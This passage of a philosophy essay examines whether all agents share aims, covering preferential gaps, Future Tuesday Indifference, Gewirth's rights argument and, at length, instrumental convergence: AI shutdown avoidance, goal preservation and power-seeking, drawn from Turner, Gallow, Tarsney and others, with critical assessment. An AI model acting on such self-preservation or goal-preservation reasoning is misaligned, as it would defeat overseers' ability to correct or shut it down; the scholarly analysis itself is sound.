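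Money-pump arguments concern losses, but they rest on assumptions that one can reject. Thornley concentrates on Completeness. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who called Completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

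An agent with such a gap might swap the egg for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it ends up with something worse than it had. But it doesn't have to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that it never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it would keep the album. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, this policy protects it from every money pump of this kind without making it act against any preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes work by Petersen (2023), who proposed a formal rule that gives similar protection.

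Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still open. Thornley's policy violates this assumption because it also considers past options, but it is hard to see why an agent should not consider what it gave up. The policy would not help Clara, though. After turning down the coffee, she would also have to turn down the cocoa, since she likes it less than coffee. She would then keep her tea even though she prefers cocoa to tea. So the case against circular preferences is stronger than the case against gaps.

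In the comments, Shah offered a small theorem to show that losses can imply something about preferences. Suppose an agent has a price for moving between any two situations, and never loses money overall on a series of moves that returns it to its starting point. If it would pay to move from A to B, and from B to C, it cannot be willing to pay to move from C back to A. Thornley agreed, but replied that this rules out only circular preferences. The theorem also assumes that the agent has a price for every move, which excludes gaps in its preferences. They agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

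This dispute matters a good deal for predicting how advanced AI systems will behave, but less for whether all agents share a final end. If Thornley is right, successful agents may not have to satisfy the four axioms. Even if they must, both the rescuer and the wrecker can satisfy them.

### Future Tuesday Indifference

The rational requirements discussed so far concern only how preferences fit together. The best argument that reason also constrains final ends comes from Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. His preferences are coherent. Suppose he gives agony a utility of −100 and a mild ache −1, but gives any pain on a future Tuesday 0. He then maximizes utility by choosing agony on Tuesday (0) over a mild ache on Wednesday (−1).

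The man need not be mistaken about the facts either. He can know that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, that he is the one who will feel it, and that nothing about Tuesdays makes pain less bad. Yet his preference seems irrational to most people. If it is irrational, and he is coherent and well informed, the fault must lie in what he wants. Hume would then be wrong that only a mistaken judgement can make a preference unreasonable.

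Parfit used a similar argument against subjectivists, who hold that all of a person's reasons come from their desires. He argued that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony. But if reasons depend on what people want now, someone who doesn't care about their future agony has no such reason. Shemmer (2020) explains in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that some subjectivists accept this conclusion, while David Sobel tries to avoid it. Sobel holds that if someone will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. Since people in agony will want it to stop, they have a reason to prevent it beforehand. The subjectivist can then criticise someone who doesn't care about their future agony without saying that reason judges final ends.

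Shemmer thinks Sobel has assumed what he needed to prove. The fact that a concern will be mine later does not show that I should act on it now, just as having a birthday in ten years does not mean I should celebrate it today. Someone who expects to lose all interest in ideas and devote their life to getting rich need not start saving now to help their future self. Shemmer defends a middle view, on which people are sometimes justified in treating their future reasons as if they already had authority. This view could explain why ordinary people ought to be prudent, but not why every possible agent must be.

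### Street's eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street takes the more radical course in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) and asks what Parfit's man would be like. Richard Chappell sets out Street's answer in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On one reading, the man stops being indifferent at midnight, when Tuesday becomes the present. He then wants to escape the operation he scheduled on Monday. His earlier self will have foreseen this and tried to stop him, so it is almost as if a different agent took over his body every Tuesday. His plans conflict with one another, which may be why he seems irrational.

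On Street's other reading, he is as indifferent to the pain on Tuesdays as he is beforehand. He feels it when it comes but stays calm, perhaps like a monk who has learned to detach himself from the pain of walking on hot coals. It is no longer obvious that he is suffering in the usual sense, or that he made a mistake in choosing Tuesday. He is very unlike other people, but he begins to make sense once one imagines him in detail.

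Street calls agents like this ideally coherent eccentrics. A more disturbing example is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's Caligula, who wants to torture people for fun and whose values are perfectly coherent and rest on no factual mistake. For Street, what someone has reason to do depends on their own values and what follows from them, so this Caligula has reason to torture people. That doesn't mean other people have any reason to let him. They can fear him, hate him and lock him up in accordance with their own values, but they can't truthfully tell him he has misunderstood what reason requires.

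Chappell objects that Street has left out the most important reading of Parfit's example. Street's calm man, whom Chappell calls Indy, has a psychology that happens to change on Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. His preferences may therefore reflect a real difference in how pain feels to him. Parfit's example should instead involve a man who experiences pain the same way every day and discounts pain on Tuesdays only because it is Tuesday.

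Chappell separates the two by offering Indy a choice. On Tuesday, a machine could make him feel intense suffering in full, after convincing him that it was Wednesday so that he didn't become detached. Or he could suffer only moderately on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane, but he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent to it, and seems as irrational as Parfit said.

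This is a good objection to using Indy's calm to explain away the intuition, but it doesn't show that the man in the third reading is incoherent. Street could accept that the man would choose Tuesday and say that he seems irrational because nobody has ever met anyone like him. While the machine is running, the man will want the pain to stop, but only because he has a false belief about what day it is. Chappell's case against him rests on the intuition that such a preference is irrational, and the disagreement is about how much weight it deserves.

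If Street is right, a man can choose agony for himself because it will fall on a Tuesday and make no mistake, and Caligula need not be making one in his cruelty either. If Parfit is right, some requirements of reason do not follow from consistency or knowledge of the facts, and one has to explain how people can recognise them. Parfit hoped that people would eventually agree about such matters, and Michael Smith has tried to derive particular desires from the idea of an ideally rational agent. Both sides can accept that a man with Future Tuesday Indifference is possible, and even if he is irrational, the thought of next Tuesday's pain does not move him.

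Also, even if Parfit's man is irrational, Caligula may not be. The man seems irrational because he treats two equally bad pains differently over something unrelated to how bad they are. A rule against arbitrary distinctions would exclude his preference. But Caligula could obey that rule, since he might enjoy everyone's suffering equally, whatever the day.

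## Survival and other aims useful to almost any agent

Agents with entirely different final ends might still want some of the same things as means, and survival is the obvious candidate. A paperclip maximiser has little in common with Caligula, but both would achieve more if they survived.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves, keep their goals, improve their abilities and acquire resources, even if their designers had given them harmless goals. He called these tendencies drives, and expected them to appear unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea as "instrumental convergence", the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise the chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations.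 He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that has to be resisted. People with very different goals file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### Why different ends call for the same means

Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal concerns the future has a reason to survive, even if it doesn't care about survival for its own sake, because it can often act later to make success more likely. Self-improvement helps because a better planner will usually find better ways to achieve its goal, and resources such as energy or money help because they have so many uses.

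An agent also has a reason to keep its final goals. A paperclip maximiser can predict that there would probably be fewer paperclips if it became a paperclip minimiser. Bostrom thinks this reason is in a sense more fundamental than the reason to survive. Suppose a program has made a hundred copies of itself, all of which want paperclips. Deleting one copy would make little difference to the number of paperclips, but changing what they all want could make a large one. He suggests that people may find this surprising because survival is usually one of their own final goals.

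Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of others who can see them, like the AI that Miller and colleagues imagined. It might want to become more compassionate, in which case one of its present goals is to have different goals. It could also drop part of a goal to save memory, if that part used a lot of it and was unlikely to affect a decision.

### What would help and what agents will do

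Bostrom's definition moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

1. Some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

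The first claim does not imply the second. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The difficulty of getting something matters too, even to someone without scruples. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Convergence?* that being a billionaire might help with many of one's ends, but trying to become one takes time and may well fail.

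The third claim is the one that makes people worry about AI, and the one Thorstad mainly argues against. It matters less for the question of a shared aim, because nearly every agent could want to survive without being willing to give up everything else for it.

### Counting outcomes

A small example shows why one might expect most agents to avoid shutdown. Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose freely among three others. Nobody knows what it wants, so treat its utilities for the four outcomes as if someone had picked four numbers between 0 and 1, independently and at random. Each outcome then has the same chance of being the machine's favourite, and three of the four require it to stay on:

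probability that the machine stays on = 3/4

With n outcomes to choose from after staying on, the probability is n/(n + 1), so 99 outcomes would make it 99%.

The machine stays on because it can then choose among three outcomes, not simply because staying on leads to more outcomes. If staying on led to one of those three at random, the machine would compare its utility for shutdown with their average utility. Each is equally likely to be higher, so the probability of staying on would be only 1/2.

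Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Thorstad explains in detail. Their model is a world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, moves to a new state and receives that state's reward. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent follows a policy that gives the highest total after this discounting.

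Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

power of s = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (highest total from s − reward at s)

Subtracting the reward at s means the agent gets no credit for where it already is. The fraction in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

To define what "most" reward functions favour, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states. In the example with four outcomes, rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of these, so staying on is better in the other 18, which is again three-quarters.

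Their theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. Suppose the first part contains a copy of the second, meaning that the second would fit inside the first if one relabelled the states. Then at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. This holds for every γ and for any starting reward function or mixture of reward functions. These models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, and a world with more options will usually contain a copy of that state. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown.

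### From shuffled rewards to actual agents

The proportion of shuffled reward functions that favour staying on is not the probability that a given agent will have one of them. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to shuffle his values, and most of them favour a crime. But this does not make him any more likely to have become a criminal. A machine that learns its values through training does not get them by shuffling either.

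This objection is weaker if the question is about possible agents rather than actual ones, since each shuffled reward function describes an agent that could exist. But the reward functions that favour shutdown also describe possible agents, and one such agent is enough to refute a claim about every possible agent.

Thorstad also questions how to count states. Suppose programmers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the same theorem implies that agents tend to go there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but notes that accepting it means giving up the counting argument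 that also supported the conclusion about shutdown.

The first example has the same weakness. If the machine cannot tell its three outcomes apart, or always values them equally, they count as one outcome, and the probability that it stays on falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The argument that Clara was irrational has a similar problem, because it depends on which differences between outcomes she could care about.

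Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who value the distant future almost as much as the present will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad points out that this does not follow from the theorems. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve one's own goals, and an agent might want that power in order to save the whales.

### Random desires and even odds

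Gallow studies instrumental convergence by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are completely unknown. Gallow assumes that we have no reason to expect Sia to like any possible world more than another, and that how much she likes some worlds is no evidence of how much she likes the rest. It follows that, for any two plans, she is equally likely to prefer either one to the other.

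This result and the figure of 3/4 are both correct. The machine is just as likely to prefer shutting down to staying on and choosing outcome A as the reverse, but three plans begin with staying on and only one with shutting down.

A reader of Gallow's draft made this point with a larger example. Suppose an agent has a million steps in which to change the world. It can make small changes throughout, or spend the first step improving its technology and then make larger changes. Each of any two complete plans may be equally likely to beat the other, even if nearly all the plans that turn out best begin by improving technology. Gallow agreed that having more plans on one side matters, but said that those plans may also be less predictable, which makes each less likely to be the best. Gallow did not know which effect would be stronger in this example.

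The expected utility of an uncertain plan is an average over many possible outcomes, and averages tend to be middling. A plan with a certain result is more likely to seem either very good or very bad to Sia, and so more likely to be her favourite. She is therefore somewhat biased towards plans that leave less to chance. Gallow also finds that she is biased towards actions that give her more choices later.

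Third, Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between prizes A and B, and can first change her desires so that she will choose B. If she cares only about the prizes, she gains nothing from the change. If she already prefers B, she will choose it anyway, and if she prefers A, the change will lead her to choose B instead. But she might also care about whether her desires change. Then there are three possible results: A with her present desires, B with her present desires, and B with changed desires. If her utilities for these are independent and drawn from the same distribution, each result is equally likely to be the one she prefers, so she will keep her desires two times out of three.

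None of these biases favours survival as such. Gallow imagines offering Sia a safe option, which ends the game, or a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with a round of roulette. If Sia chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to start by playing roulette.

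Gallow concludes that if we know only that Sia's desires are random, we should not give better than even odds that she will choose what helps her survive, improve her own mind, develop technology or acquire resources. The machine in the example had better than even odds of staying on, but only because staying on gave it more choices, whereas in Russian roulette an agent gets more choices by risking death.

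### How far power ranks an agent's options

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in instrumental convergence. For Tarsney, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which would leave the world much as its death would, but it can also act. If so, survival leaves open everything that death would, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose survival than death, provided that it gives up nothing by surviving.

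The result is even stronger if an agent that survived could take the probabilities death would give to the various outcomes and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that likes some outcomes more than others would then do better by surviving, so an agent with random goals would choose survival with probability 1.

This seems close to an aim that every agent must have, but it assumes that being alive and doing nothing is equivalent to being dead. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. An agent that wants to be dead right away cannot get what it wants by staying alive and doing nothing.

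More generally, Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes, not how they bring them about. Tarsney accepts that no aim would have a probability of 1 if agents could also have a strong enough aversion to a particular kind of action. Gallow allows for such preferences, and proves that for any action available to Sia, infinitely many sets of desires would make it her best choice. So whether any aim is useful to every agent depends partly on whether agents can care about their own actions as well as the results, as people certainly seem to.

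Tarsney's results also have limited use for predicting what agents will do, because most real choices close off some possibilities and open up others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Consider an easily pleased agent, for whom one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1, and a demanding agent, for whom one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The highest expected utilities they can get are:

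| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Demanding | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent prefers the first position and the demanding agent prefers the second. We can't say which position an unknown agent would probably choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict even which of two positions an agent with random goals is more likely to choose.

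Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome would help with almost any goal. It may be much less informative in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and may mean giving up a quiet life.

### What it takes to promote a goal

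Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that assessing these claims requires saying what it is to promote a goal. On the simplest account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires an alternative to compare the action with. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing further. Doing nothing then seems to promote his goal. But if we compare every action with doing nothing, then doing nothing can't promote any goal, because we would be comparing it with itself.

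Sharadin considers other baselines and concludes that the best version of this account is contrastive, meaning that an action promotes a goal only compared with a particular alternative. This makes some claims about convergence less alarming. Whatever Brett wants, he will probably do better by eating people than by eating poison. But people have no reason to fear Brett unless those are likely to be his only options.

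Acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but often no better than acquiring a moderate amount. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class must avoid becoming too rich. Enormous resources would be useful to an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi forever, but even that agent may find pursuing them harder and riskier than pursuing fewer.

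Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit that goal better. Counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but getting richer does not, unless the goal itself involves riches. By the same reasoning, merely staying alive would not promote the goal either. But staying alive gives the agent time to finish counting, and defenders of this view usually allow that raising the chance of success can also promote a goal, so the question of which alternatives to compare comes up again.

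The contrastive account gives more support to the claim that survival is useful to almost any agent than to the same claim about wealth, because the alternative to surviving is usually clear. But how long an agent has reason to survive depends on its goal. A machine that wants only to buy a stick of gum has a reason to survive until it buys the gum, but no reason to survive for another year.

### Whether an agent must keep its goals

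Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can give up a goal without being irrational about means. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The case for instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality.

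Suppose a paperclip maximiser stops wanting paperclips. Making paperclips is then no longer one of its goals, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. If it had no good reason to stop, that would be a failure of ends-rationality. So, according to Southan and colleagues, a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its goals merely because doing so would help it achieve them.

In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one reader objected that the dispute is only about the word "goal". The reader used "final goal" to mean something an agent cares about the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would presumably have refused a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he could foresee the murders.

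Another objection, quoted in the post on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, is that AI systems may well judge the future by their present values. Such an agent would try to maximise

the expected value of V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are future states of the world and V₀ measures how good each of them is by the values the agent has now. If a change in its values would lead to worse states by that measure, the agent has a reason now to prevent the change.

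These objections are convincing when an agent can foresee the change. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could take a pill at noon that would make it hate paperclips from one o'clock. At noon it still wants paperclips, and taking the pill is a poor way to get them. Southan and colleagues' argument is more persuasive if the agent's goal lapses without the agent having made an earlier choice that the goal gave it reason to avoid. Their argument is also about what rationality requires, so even if it succeeds, agents might keep their goals in practice.

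The dispute also matters for survival, because an agent that wants to survive only to achieve its goals has little reason to preserve a future self that will no longer share them.

### Each agent's own survival

The best case for instrumental convergence makes it reasonable to expect that many agents will want to survive, at least for a while, if their goals concern the future and survival gives them more influence over it. But it doesn't show that they will want survival for its own sake. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AI systems with the same goals, in which the weaker may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger can take control. If the weaker system wanted to survive only to achieve those goals, it would lose nothing it cared about. A creature could come to want for its own sake what it first wanted as a means, but usefulness alone doesn't bring about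 that change.

Some agents would not want to survive even as a means. If an agent's only desire is to die and it can do so at once, staying alive is no use to it. A machine whose final goal is its own permanent shutdown might stay on for an hour to destroy a device that would restart it, but after that it would have no reason to stay on.

The agents that do want to survive don't necessarily want the same outcome, since each wants its own survival. Power does not always lead to conflict. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody minds because they all like the same toppings. But Anna and Ben want different outcomes and neither will give way, so Anna can get the raft only if Ben cannot stop her.

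Philosophers have tried to base moral or political conclusions on what is useful to everyone. As Sharadin recounts, John Rawls argued that people would want certain "primary goods" whatever their idea of a good life, and used this in his theory of justice. Mark Schroeder, who bases reasons on desires, suggested that some actions could promote any agent's desires, and that this might explain how moral reasons can apply to everyone. If he is right, morality would not need a shared final end, but someone would have to show that moral actions are useful to every agent. Showing that others owe an agent what it needs also takes a further argument, such as the one Alan Gewirth gave for rights.

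On one common reading, Kant used a similar idea to argue for helping others. Beings with limited abilities will sometimes need help, whatever their aims, so each has a reason to want a world in which people help one another. But a being powerful enough never to need help would lack that reason.

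## Gewirth's argument from an agent's needs to everyone's rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that because every agent needs certain things to act, every agent must respect the right of others to have them. His conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, is that agents must "act in accord with the generic rights" of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own. Generic rights are rights to whatever an agent needs to act at all, or to have a general chance of success, regardless of its goals.

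The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* divides these needs into freedom and well-being. Freedom is controlling one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice. Well-being has three levels. The basic level includes life, health, food and mental equilibrium. The second covers what keeps an agent's abilities from shrinking, such as not being the victim of theft or broken promises. The third covers what expands those abilities, such as education and income.

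Suppose Anna and Ben reach an island after the shipwreck, each with a barrel of drinking water. Anna wants to build a boat. Ben wants to carve a statue and doesn't care whether Anna finishes the boat. Either could steal the other's water.

The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, presents Gewirth's argument in three stages. Applied to the island, they are:

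1. Anna must accept that she ought to defend the general conditions of her agency, such as her water supply, unless she is willing to accept damage to her ability to act.
2. She must therefore claim a right to those conditions. Ben ought not to take her water against her will, and ought to help her if he can when she cannot get water herself.
3. She must therefore grant the same right to Ben and to every other agent.

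If the argument works, Anna must leave Ben's water alone even if she cares nothing about him and would never be caught.

### Claims an agent cannot deny

Like Christine Korsgaard, Gewirth tries to base morality on what it is to act, and he starts from the agent's own point of view. Each step of his argument has to be a claim that Anna cannot deny without implying that she is not an agent. Gewirth and Beyleveld call such claims dialectically necessary.

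Someone who says in fluent English "I can't speak a word of English" is in a similar position. The speaker cannot sensibly maintain this claim, even though the sentence does not contradict itself and saying it doesn't make the speaker forget the language. Beyleveld explains in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding* that an agent that rejects a dialectically necessary claim is still an agent but has misunderstood what being an agent involves.

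The argument would show only that every rational agent must think that all agents have rights, not that they have them. Gewirth thought this made no practical difference, because what a rational agent ought to do is what it is rationally justified in thinking it ought to do. An unavoidable belief could still be false, but an agent that holds it can hardly plan as if it were.

### What Anna has to defend

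The first stage relies on the principle that someone who needs something to achieve a purpose ought to secure it or give up the purpose. Anna needs water to build a boat, and she would need it for almost anything else she might do on the island. She doesn't have to think her purposes are morally good. Even a burglar thinks burglary is worth doing, in the minimal sense that he chooses to do it.

This is the strongest part of the argument because the claim is so limited. It is only about what Anna must do if she wants to go on acting. It doesn't depend on her wanting to survive at all, let alone for its own sake, or on survival being useful for most goals.

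The argument is most secure when it covers only what an agent needs in order to act at all, and it becomes less secure as the list of needs gets longer. Beyleveld points out that agents with a different biology might not need the air that humans breathe, and that peanuts are healthy for some people and dangerous for others. He therefore describes the needs abstractly and leaves the details until someone applies the principle to a particular agent. But some needs are doubtful even when described abstractly. For example, an agent that wants only to sit under a tree has little use for education or income.

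### From a need to a right

Many people need things that nobody owes them, so the step from "I need this" to "you ought not to take it" requires an argument. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, argues by contradiction. Anna starts with the claim "I must have freedom and well-being." Suppose she denies that she has a right to them. Then, Gewirth says, she must also accept the following:

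- It is not the case that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone.
- Other people may therefore take them away.
- It is therefore permissible for me not to have them.

The last claim contradicts the one she started with, so she has to accept that she has the right.

Martin Golding objected that "must" and "permissible" belong to different kinds of judgement. On his reading, "I must have water" states a need, while "Ben may take it" gives moral permission, so the two do not conflict. Gewirth replied that both are prudential, meaning that Anna judges them by what she needs in order to act. By that standard, she cannot say both that she must have the water and that it is all right for her not to have it.

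This answers the charge of ambiguity, but it makes the conclusion weaker. Ben's taking the water is unacceptable by the standard of what Anna needs, but nothing so far shows that Ben has any reason to judge his actions by that standard. A chess player must protect her king, and an attack on it is bad by the standard of what she needs to win, but she doesn't conclude that her opponent ought not to attack. One could reply that chess players have agreed to compete, whereas Anna never agreed to go thirsty. That may well help explain why stealing her water is wrong, but then the explanation involves more than her need for it.

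Golding also suggested that an amoralist might not use the word "right", and so would neither claim a right nor deny having one. The contradiction would then never arise. Gewirth answered that even an amoralist must use "ought" about some things. If Anna can keep her water only by hiding it, she must think "I ought to hide the water." She must then think "I ought to be free to hide it", and therefore "Ben ought not to stop me."

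The first of these thoughts is hard for a sensible agent to avoid. The next is about what has to happen for her plan to succeed, not what she should do. She may also need the night to be dark, but it doesn't follow that the moon ought to stay behind a cloud. Unlike the moon, Ben can understand a demand, and Gewirth thinks this matters. Gewirth distinguishes making a demand of someone from assuming that they accept the rule behind it, and admits that at this stage there is no assurance that others will comply. But if Ben can understand the demand and still have no reason to meet it, Anna has not yet shown that he ought to.

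Beyleveld has another argument for this step. Anna must oppose interference with what she needs, and he thinks she is committed to opposing it only if she claims a right against it. But Anna would also oppose a shark's interference, and act accordingly, without thinking she had a right against the shark. She could see Ben the same way, as a more intelligent threat. This would be a chilling view of Ben, but in taking it she wouldn't obviously be denying that she is an agent.

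### MacIntyre's objection

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who compared believing in human rights to believing in witches and unicorns, thought that Gewirth had introduced the idea of a right without justifying it. If I claim a right because I have certain characteristics, I must grant it to anyone else who has them, and others ought not to interfere with me. Neither follows from my saying that I need something, however badly.

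MacIntyre added that claims to rights make sense only where there are socially established rules of a kind that not every society has had. Claiming a right without such rules would be like trying to cash a cheque in a society that had no money. If so, an agent could understand what it needed without having the concept of a right.

In *A Brief Rejoinder*, Gewirth (1985) replies that the claims rest on the needs of action and that the "must" in them belongs to the ordinary language of practical advocacy. He also denies that he has described only the individualists of modern society, since every agent wants to fulfil its purposes. Elsewhere he gives the example of slaves who claimed a right to freedom against their masters. The slaves had made no agreement with their masters and did not have to assume that the masters would recognise the claim.

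The example is a good answer to the point about rules, because people can intelligibly claim a right that their society denies them. But besides saying that they needed freedom for their own purposes, the slaves were surely making the moral claim that their masters were treating them unjustly. So the example doesn't show that need alone can produce a right, and MacIntyre's first point still stands.

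### From Anna's right to Ben's

Suppose that Anna must claim a right to her water. Gewirth asks what she could base it on. If she said she had the right because she works hard, she would have to admit that she would lose it if she became lazy. But the argument so far implies that she must claim the right as long as she is an agent, lazy or not. Being an agent must therefore be enough to have the right. Ben is an agent, so he has it too.

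Beyleveld separates two conclusions that one might draw if Anna must claim a right for herself. The first, which nobody disputes, is that Ben must claim one for himself. Gewirth needs the further conclusion that Anna must accept Ben's right.

The sentence "I am here" shows how this might not follow. Anna cannot sensibly deny it, whether she is lazy or hardworking and however she reached the island. By the same reasoning, being able to think would be enough to be where Anna is, so Ben, who can think, would have to be there too. But he may be on the other side of the island, where he can also truthfully think "I am here". Both must accept the sentence, but "here" refers to a different place for each.

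A prudential right may work in the same way. If Anna's right is what others ought to do by the standard of her needs, then Ben's right is what others ought to do by the standard of his. She can accept that stealing his water is bad by Ben's standard without adopting that standard. If instead her right binds everyone, regardless of whose needs it serves, she has to grant Ben the same right. But then her own needs were not enough to justify claiming it.

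The philosopher Bernard Williams made an influential objection of this kind. As Beyleveld presents it, Anna would have to respect Ben's claim only if she needed Ben to have his water, and she may not need that. Beyleveld replies that this misreads the argument, which starts from the fact that Anna has to accept her own claim, not from her need. On his account, her needs determine what she claims a right to, while she has to claim it because of what she must accept in understanding herself as an agent. This is a fair correction, but Anna also has to accept the sentence "I am here", and that sentence is still about her.

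In *Protagonist and subject in Gewirth's argument for human rights*, Chitty agrees that the most prominent objection misunderstands the argument, but finds another fault. He distinguishes the protagonist, whom the argument is supposed to convince, from the subject, whom its statements are about. He argues that the early, prudential part of the argument is valid only because the protagonist and the subject are the same person. Anna is both when she reasons about her own water, but when she reasons about Ben's, he is the subject. Beyleveld takes Chitty to mean that Anna would have to defend Ben's agency only as far as her own willingness to act required it. For example, she might leave his water alone because she needed his help to launch the boat, then take it once the boat was afloat.

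In *The Foundational Role of the Principle of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth's Argument*, Beyleveld and Bos (2009) respond that Anna has to consider her rights on prudential grounds only because she, like every agent, must reason about means and ends. They hold that logical considerations take priority over prudential ones, so she must grant Ben's rights even if doing so doesn't serve her purposes. Beyleveld adds that Anna could not be the particular agent she is without being an agent, and concludes that she must regard being an agent as the basis of her right.

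But something can be necessary for having a claim without being the whole basis of it. Nobody can be Tom's mother without being a mother, but a woman who has to look after Tom because he is her son doesn't have to look after everyone else's sons. Similarly, Anna may have to be an agent to claim her water, but her claim could still rest on the fact that her own agency is at stake.

Beyleveld also argues from what Anna can intelligibly ask of Ben. She cannot expect him to accept a demand that would require him to deny his own agency, so her demands must be compatible with his defending his water. He concludes that she must let Ben's necessary commitments guide her reasoning. At most, this seems to limit what she can demand. She could still steal Ben's barrel while he slept, without telling him that he ought to hand it over.

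### Adding impartiality

In an argument first published in 2012, Beyleveld tries to defend the step from need to right by supposing that Anna is impartial, so that she treats Ben's needs as having the same authority over her actions as her own. She already accepts that she ought to defend her water unless she is willing to go without it. She must then accept that she ought to defend Ben's water unless he is willing to go without it, and Beyleveld says that this amounts to granting Ben a right. Because impartiality only extended to Ben the attitude Anna already had towards herself, Beyleveld concludes that this attitude must already have been a claim to a right.

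But both attitudes place duties on Anna. "I ought to defend Ben's water" is something she owes to Ben, so it looks like a right that Ben has against her. "I ought to defend my water" is also a requirement on Anna. To have a right against Ben, she needs the further claim that Ben ought to leave her water alone, and that doesn't follow from her attitude towards herself. If we assumed that Ben must be impartial too, he would have a duty towards Anna, but that duty would come from the assumption of impartiality.

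The argument better supports a conditional conclusion. People who already believe that all agents deserve equal concern and respect, and accept that agents ought to defend what they need, have good reason to accept something like Gewirth's principle. Beyleveld applies this to human rights law, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights says all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. But this conclusion assumes impartiality, so it cannot show that every agent must be impartial, and it gives the wrecker who wants everyone to drown no reason to change.

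### Unusual agents

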